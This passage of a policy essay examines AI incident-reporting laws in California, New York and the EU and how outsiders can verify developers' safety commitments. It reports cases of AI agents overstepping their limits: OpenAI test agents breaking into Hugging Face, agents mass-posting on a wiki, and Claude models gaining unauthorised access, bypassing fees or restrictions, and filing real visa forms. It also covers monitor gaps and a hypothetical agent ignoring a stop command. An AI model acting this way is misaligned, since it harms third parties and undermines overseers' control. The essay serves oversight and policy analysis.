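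In both states, every developer above the computing threshold has a duty to report, but only those that also exceed the revenue threshold can be fined for not reporting. A start-up with revenue below that threshold that trained a very large model would therefore have to report a fatal loss of control, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

The public will learn little from individual reports because both states exempt them from public-records laws, although officials may pass them to other parts of government. The California Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, and its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. New York's first summary is due a year later. Secrecy is useful because a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat the incident, and because companies will probably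 be franker if competitors can't read what they write. But if only two or three developers have incidents in a year, readers of an anonymised summary can't tell which of them handled theirs badly.

### One power failure, four deadlines

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code sells an AI agent for managing buildings. A hospital in Lyon uses the agent to control its power supply. On Monday 1 March 2027, the agent ignores a command to stop and cuts the power to a ward, and two patients suffer serious injuries.

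At 10:00 on 3 March, the hospital tells the developer that the agent caused the failure and that two patients are badly hurt. Nobody knows yet whether the agent malfunctioned or an engineer gave it a wrong instruction. At 15:00 on 5 March, the developer's staff find in the logs that the agent ignored the command. They also find that a hospital in Albany, New York, runs the same agent on its own cloud account, where the developer can't switch it off. On 9 March, the developer's incident panel formally classifies the event as a loss of control.

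| Duty | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states: imminent danger in Albany | 5 March, 15:00 | 6 March, 15:00 | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York: standard report | 5 March, 15:00 | 8 March, 15:00 | The office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code: serious harm to health | 3 March | 18 March | AI Office and, where appropriate, the French authorities |
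| California: standard report | 5 March | 20 March | Office of Emergency Services |

The EU reporting period starts first because, under the Code, the company only has to know that its model was involved in serious harm. For the two states' periods to start, the company must also have reason to think that it lost control of the model. Neither state's law requires the harm to happen in that state, so the injuries in Lyon count. New York's law covers this model because it also runs in Albany.

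A developer that waited for its panel would miss New York's deadline by a day. Counting from the earlier date is safer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives two starting points joined by "or", so the developer might argue that the deadline runs only from the panel's decision, but this reading would let any company postpone the deadline by postponing a meeting. Under California's law, which refers only to "discovering" the incident, a company could more easily claim that it discovered a loss of control on 9 March, which would move the deadline to 24 March.

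Small changes in the facts can shift the European deadline considerably. If one of the patients died, the report would be due by 13 March. If the power cut caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it would be due on 5 March, perhaps before anyone had finished reading the logs. Early reports will often be wrong about the cause, so the Code requires updates and both states accept amended reports.

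If the agent had instead destroyed a €4 million generator without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it in either state, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. In Europe, the developer might still have to report the damage as serious harm to property. Engineers would learn almost as much from a near-miss like this as from the version with injuries.

### The Hugging Face incident

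In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to work out separately how long detection and disclosure took.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it shouldn't have |
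| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role publicly |
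| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, two days after the alert, but detection was much slower. The alert came eight days after the break-in and more than seven weeks after staff first saw warning signs. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion by then, without OpenAI's help. OpenAI admits that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response, and that the people leading the July response didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. The main failure was in classification, the first step of the procedure, because nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood how serious the early signs were.

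None of the legal deadlines would have helped with this. If the reporting period began on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU's five-day rule and 4 August under California's. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before all three dates. Because the deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, a developer with poor monitoring can meet all of them even if an attack goes undetected for weeks.

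GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion, so the clause on deception was the only one that might have applied. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but a prosecutor would have had to show that they deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. If a law on critical AI incidents doesn't cover AI agents breaking into another company, its threshold is too high. California could lower it without overloading officials by requiring only a short notice whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems.

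After the incident, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training run and extended its monitoring to tests like those in which the incident began. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Severe alerts now page researchers and security engineers, who follow the 30-minute rule for pausing described earlier. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. These changes address the failure in May fairly directly, provided that engineers aren't penalized for stopping an expensive run over a false alarm.

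OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect a new kind.

The investigation was unusually open. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behaviour. According to Common Dreams, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for collaborating and argued that no company can solve AI safety by working in secret. David Krueger, the founder of the advocacy group Evitable, saw no reason to celebrate a company for disclosing a danger it had created. GovAI points out that the investigations were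 voluntary and limited in scope, and that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation. OpenAI could have released much less, and might have done so if the incident had been more embarrassing.

### Incidents that fit no category

A second OpenAI case shows that how a company classifies an incident can affect how soon it is disclosed. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had treated the posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers didn't intend, not as a security incident. The Hugging Face breach went through an ordinary security process, which led to disclosure within days. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the breach. A spokesperson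 said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish a framework. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed one reporting standard, the EU Code, but accepts that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. OpenAI's excuse is therefore partly fair, but the company didn't need a standard to tell the wiki's owner. A developer should also want to know quickly when its agent fills a stranger's website with posts, even if the damage is trivial, because the next agent that behaves this way might do it to a more important website.

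On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to computer systems. It asked its outside testers to follow best practices, and in early September it described its response to security incidents, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Under the two states' definitions, unauthorised access alone wouldn't oblige Anthropic to report any of the three. In Europe, its duty to report would depend on whether a breach was serious.

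The best-documented Anthropic case came to light in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

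About five months passed between the May applications and the public disclosure. The delay could have come from slow detection, which calls for better monitoring of tests, or from slow disclosure, which calls for a deadline. Outsiders can tell which it was if the company publishes the date of detection along with the dates of the incident and the disclosure, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face.

### The White House and the Joint Commitment

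At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. The four-point commitment focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The controls include monitoring what models can do, which should help companies notice incidents. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a voluntary step towards self-regulation and mostly welcomes it, but argues that it leaves other questions open. A signatory that broke the commitment would face criticism, but not the kind of fine SB 53 imposes.

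The federal government demanded incident reports separately, after the visa applications. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose any incident with their models "immediately" and to repair the damage fast. That is stricter than any of the three deadlines above, but there was no process for reporting incidents. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design one. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

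A federal process could eventually replace part of the state rules. Both states may let developers comply instead with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as their own, though New York would still require a copy of each report. A single process would spare a company from writing three versions of the same account during an emergency. But states would be worse off if the federal definition of an incident were as narrow as their own, because the main problem so far has been which incidents count.

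*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) covers the choices California faces in applying SB 53, including how officials should triage the information they receive. It argues that the state will need to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have drawn on California's approach, so a narrow reading of SB 53 in California could spread.

### When to call the police

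When a user threatens violence, the model may have worked as intended and refused to help. There may then be no AI incident to report, but the company may know something that the police don't.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated checks and human reviewers flagged it for promoting violence. The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its test for a referral, and contacted the police only after the attack.

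Monitoring worked in that OpenAI found the account eight months before the shooting and people read the conversations. The problem was that they tested for an imminent threat, and someone who describes violent plans in June and acts on them in February will rarely look like one in June. The ban also had limited effect because the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

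Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without mentioning a target, a method or a time. Under the new rules, it would have referred the June account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said that mental health and behavioural experts were helping it assess difficult cases. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

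Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look into the attacker again, or they might have added it to an already long file and done nothing more. Their earlier contact with the attacker is still a reason to refer, because they could have combined the conversations with what they already knew, while OpenAI had only the conversations.

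Companies have good reasons not to refer every flagged user to the police. Many people write violent fiction, vent about an employer or describe intrusive thoughts they will never act on. An armed police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot, or anyone else, if they think the police might read what they write. Reviewers can also misjudge a user they have never met, in a country whose slang or politics they don't know. A looser test for referral will therefore harm some innocent people, and the company will rarely find out.

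The incident laws offer little guidance on referring users to the police. A conversation about a planned shooting isn't a critical safety incident under either state's definition, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply to it. The incident section of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no rule on referrals either, and only has staff consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". The duty of therapists is a closer model. Since 1976, California's courts have required a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But therapists know their patients and are trained to judge such threats, while a reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text and an email address.

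A company could rely less on a single yes-or-no test by having two reporting routes. Reviewers would call emergency services immediately if an attack seemed close. If a threat seemed credible but not imminent, a second reviewer trained in assessing violence would read the conversations within a day or two and decide whether to send a non-urgent report to a specialist police unit. The June account would probably have fallen under the second route. The company should also keep the conversations while it decides, because the police may ask a question months later that it can answer only with the full text.

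## Checking whether the commitments are kept

The public learned how OpenAI had handled the Tumbler Ridge account mostly because the Wall Street Journal reported it after the shooting. Companies do most of their monitoring, logging and vetting out of public view. To check whether a company kept a commitment, an outsider has to work out from the wording what would count as breaking it, and then find evidence of what the company did.

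### A test for the wording

Outsiders can check a promise if they can answer five questions from its text:

1. Who has to act?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What exactly do they have to do?
4. By when?
5. What record would show that they had failed?

Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with no more than 30 days between the date a report covers and its publication. The duty took effect on 24 February 2026. According to The Next Web, the August report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, so Anthropic met the six-month limit with ten days to spare and the 30-day limit exactly. The next report is due by 14 February 2027.

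The table applies the test to three of Anthropic's commitments on monitoring, logs and remediation. They come from different versions of its policy.

| | Monitoring (version 2.2) | Logs (version 3.4) | Remediation (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Specify in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and review performance | "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities" | Mitigate or patch reported vulnerabilities that enable catastrophic harm |
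| Who acts? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trigger | Releasing a model under ASL-3 | Crossing the automated research threshold | Someone tells Anthropic |
| Action | Partly clear, since Anthropic chooses the evidence | Mostly clear, but "critical" has no definition | Unclear, since "mitigate" could mean many things |
| Deadline | "reasonable cadence" | 1 January 2027, but only as a goal in the Roadmap | "promptly" |
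| Record of failure | None that Anthropic had to publish | Status in the Risk Reports | None that Anthropic had to publish |

Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers weren't running on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and the monitoring commitment was in force for most of that time. This looks like a failure that a regular review should catch, but an outsider can't show that Anthropic broke the commitment, because the company may have carried out every review it had planned without including those platforms.

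Google DeepMind's wording is weaker still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes its statement that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This wording doesn't specify who must decide, and it makes the update optional even if monitoring shows a need for one.

The commitment on logs is the best documented of the three, because Anthropic undertakes to publish its progress and have at least one disinterested outside party review it. The word "critical" weakens the commitment, since Anthropic could leave a training run out of the logs and later explain that it hadn't considered the run critical. Customers can partly test the separate 30-day rule for their conversations, as described earlier, but nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it deletes a conversation on day 31.

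Under the remediation commitment, the only outsider who knows when the time limit for a fix started is the person who reported the jailbreak. That person could test the same prompt every week to see whether it still worked, but might have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The current policy has no separate promise to fix jailbreaks, so outsiders have no newer commitment to check.

### How researchers have scored the frameworks

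Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI applied a much longer test to all twelve published frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% if it didn't mention the practice to 100% if the description was exemplary. One researcher scored three of the four main areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

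The totals run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot just by borrowing from their competitors.

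The scores for monitoring, incidents and audits are more useful here than the totals.

| What the study scored | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | Six companies, 10% or less |
| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | Nine companies, 10% or less |
| Escalation and incident response | NVIDIA, 75%; Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere, 10% or less |
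| Measurable limits for safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak rate | Nobody above 10% | |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies, 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90%; Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, 10% |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | | All twelve, 0% |

Two companies with the same total can differ considerably on these points. NVIDIA and xAI both score 16% overall, but NVIDIA scores 14% and xAI 5% in the area covering safeguards and monitoring. For readers who care mainly about what happens after release, the individual rows are more useful than the overall ranking.

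The study also discloses two weaknesses. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Some of the wording that earned the policy marks, including the monitoring commitment in the first table and the promise to prepare for emergency restrictions, isn't in version 3.4. The new version adds Risk Reports and outside reviews of them, so its total score could be higher or lower.

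The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers more than the companies' frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. According to the index, the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

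The next table compares the two assessments for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: total | Future of Life Institute: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The assessments rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their narrower focus, since Meta makes more explicit commitments on paper while other assessments also count things like safety research. The index's cut-off date also matters, because its experts graded Anthropic before the July break-ins and the August disclosure about the contractor platforms.

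METR's comparison records which of nine common elements each framework contains, but doesn't grade the frameworks. All twelve have some form of deployment safeguards and accountability, nine have capability thresholds, and eight have conditions for halting development. This is a good way to find out what a company has left out completely, but a framework listed as having "accountability" could require an annual external audit or only express a vague intention to consult experts. None of the nine elements deals specifically with log retention, jailbreak repair or incident response.

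These scores measure what companies have written. NVIDIA scores highest for incident response largely because it promises regular safety drills, but no outsider knows whether it holds them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that does good work but writes little about it, and overrate one that describes good practices but doesn't follow them. They also scored whether a process exists, not whether it works, so a company could score highly for commissioning an audit even if its auditor knew nothing about classifiers.

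### The case for flexible wording

Companies have a serious argument for vague commitments. Anthropic writes that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed. Microsoft similarly says its qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. Anthropic's trouble with its own 2023 rules supports both companies' arguments. A precise rule can also be the wrong one, and engineers who have to satisfy it may neglect something more dangerous.

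Anthropic admits that flexibility has a drawback, since companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The argument for flexibility is strong for methods but much weaker for dates and records. Suppose Anthropic promised to fix or contain every universal jailbreak within 14 days of confirming it, and to list the dates of each report, confirmation, fix and retest in its next Risk Report. Engineers could still choose the repair. If 14 days was too short for a hard case, the company could miss the deadline and publish the reason. Outsiders would then learn something from every case, including those that went badly.

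### Anthropic's checks on its own conduct

Anthropic already has a comply-or-explain rule of this kind. It must follow the practices its Risk Reports describe or report noteworthy departures from them. These descriptions can be quite detailed. For example, an appendix to the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company monitors internal use of its models, including evaluations of the monitors and their important limitations.

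The rule still allows long delays in disclosure, though. If Anthropic had switched off one of those monitors on 16 July 2026, the day after the period the August report covers, it could have waited until February 2027 to disclose it. Anthropic also decides which departures are noteworthy, and it can't report one it doesn't know about. It hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report, so nobody comparing that report with the company's practice would have thought to look there.

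Employees are better placed to notice breaches. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported the problem and update the board every quarter. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports and could spot a false statement in one.

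The public sees almost none of this checking. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell others. It could easily improve on this by publishing how many reports it receives and confirms each year, which would reveal nothing about who made them.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would check, for example, that the Risk Report came out on time and that the chief executive approved it. Anthropic could therefore get a clean result for a year in which its classifiers weren't running on 133 million exchanges. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

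Outside reviews of the Risk Reports themselves are more thorough. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted copy, have 30 days to comment, and judge the reasoning as well as the redactions. Anthropic has to obtain such a review only if a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, as described earlier, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust hadn't asked.

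For the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether part of the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and described the section as candid and largely faithful. The review also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have described the incident more abstractly. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent auditor, but it had read more of the evidence than any outsider, and human reviewers now know which incident to ask about.

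### Outside evaluators and their terms

METR's reviews show how much access matters. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, METR objects that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. A procedural review would have recorded only that Anthropic had conducted a survey.

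The terms changed during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But because of the veto, readers have to trust that Anthropic would also have let a harsher review appear.

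Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists four organisations that now work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
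| METR's misalignment review, 20 October | Internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact |
| METR's automated research review, 5 November | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| Four assessors embedded at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

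For the November review, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Such disclosure is a valuable safeguard because readers learn from it that evidence is missing, as they did when Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's wider assessment of AI progress.

Anthropic compares METR's embedded staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers. METR is there by agreement, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement after a report it disliked. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and fewer rights to publish. Still, working inside the company for months lets embedded staff ask questions that a reviewer who only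 receives a finished report can't, such as why a certain platform has no logs.

The arrangements have already produced unfavorable findings. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

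### Documented lapses

Outsiders discovered very few of the known lapses, and the public often learned of them months later.

| Lapse | Extent | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and logging off on Anthropic's contractor platforms | Eleven months, to April 2026 | Apparently Anthropic | 14 August 2026 |
| Contractors using Anthropic's models without permission | Several weeks | An outsider, who sent a tip in April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
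| Claude models entering real computer systems during tests | Three incidents | Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 test runs | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI agents gaining internet access they shouldn't have had | Over seven weeks from the first signs to the alert | OpenAI | 21 July 2026 |
| xAI releasing Grok 4 without a model card | At its release in July 2025 | Anyone who looked for the card | Immediately |

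The xAI case was easy to spot because the public could see that there was no model card, the document in which a company normally publishes a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's framework had committed it to sharing such results. Failures inside a company are not publicly visible in this way.

The contractor case is the most serious lapse in the duties to monitor and keep logs. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking and stopped the system from sending the traffic for review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. One failure therefore disabled three of the duties at once. The raw transcripts survived, so they could be searched later.

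Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor as a red-teamer, and their questions would have looked like part of the job. If five of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Reading all 378 would have taken a few people a few days.

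In the second case, contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without classifiers that block answers about biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of being told about it and closed off the route the same day. It held news of both lapses for its next Risk Report, so the public didn't learn of either for about four months.

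Disclosure can also be incomplete. After the July announcement, the office of US Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic hadn't fully answered questions about the incidents. The office asked which period and models the 141,006 runs covered, whether Anthropic could now say there had been only three incidents, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. Anthropic had said in August that it was planning an independent review with METR.

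Anthropic has since begun to publish some findings between Risk Reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including the government form case mentioned earlier and models that got around a fee or an access restriction to reach data. The company notified the US agencies involved and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't ask the organisations for their accounts of what happened.

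The number of known lapses is a poor guide to which company behaves worst. Anthropic has so many lapses in the table partly because it publishes so much, and The Next Web found that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of the company after the August report, on the assumption that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Companies will disclose less if journalists and customers punish every disclosure, so it makes more sense to be suspicious of a large developer that never reports a failure.

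### Verification under California law

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties, because the state can fine a large developer that departs from its published framework. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what legally counts as a violation, and the fines may encourage companies to keep their wording vague.

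*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi and others published in November 2026, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to check what they say. The report argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It also treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open choice for the state. That detail matters because officials can't verify vague claims. If California required every framework to specify an actor, a trigger, an action, a deadline and a record for each duty, inspectors would have specific claims to check.

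The expert report that inspired SB 53 stressed the need for checks, warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). It gave the example of tobacco companies that distorted what the public knew about smoking. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the New York and Illinois laws, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

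California's legislators have also tried to address the lack of checkers. In August 2026 they passed a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would give independent verification organisations a formal role in examining AI safety claims, and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary, so the companies most in need of checking could stay out. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

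The law should let auditors choose which systems to examine, because an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public products in 2025 would have found working classifiers and missed the contractor platforms. Keeping auditors independent is also difficult, because few people have the necessary expertise and they tend to change employers. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one is now at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the California office that receives incident reports. US law already makes some financial auditors wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a company they have audited, and California could apply the same rule to anyone who audits an AI developer.
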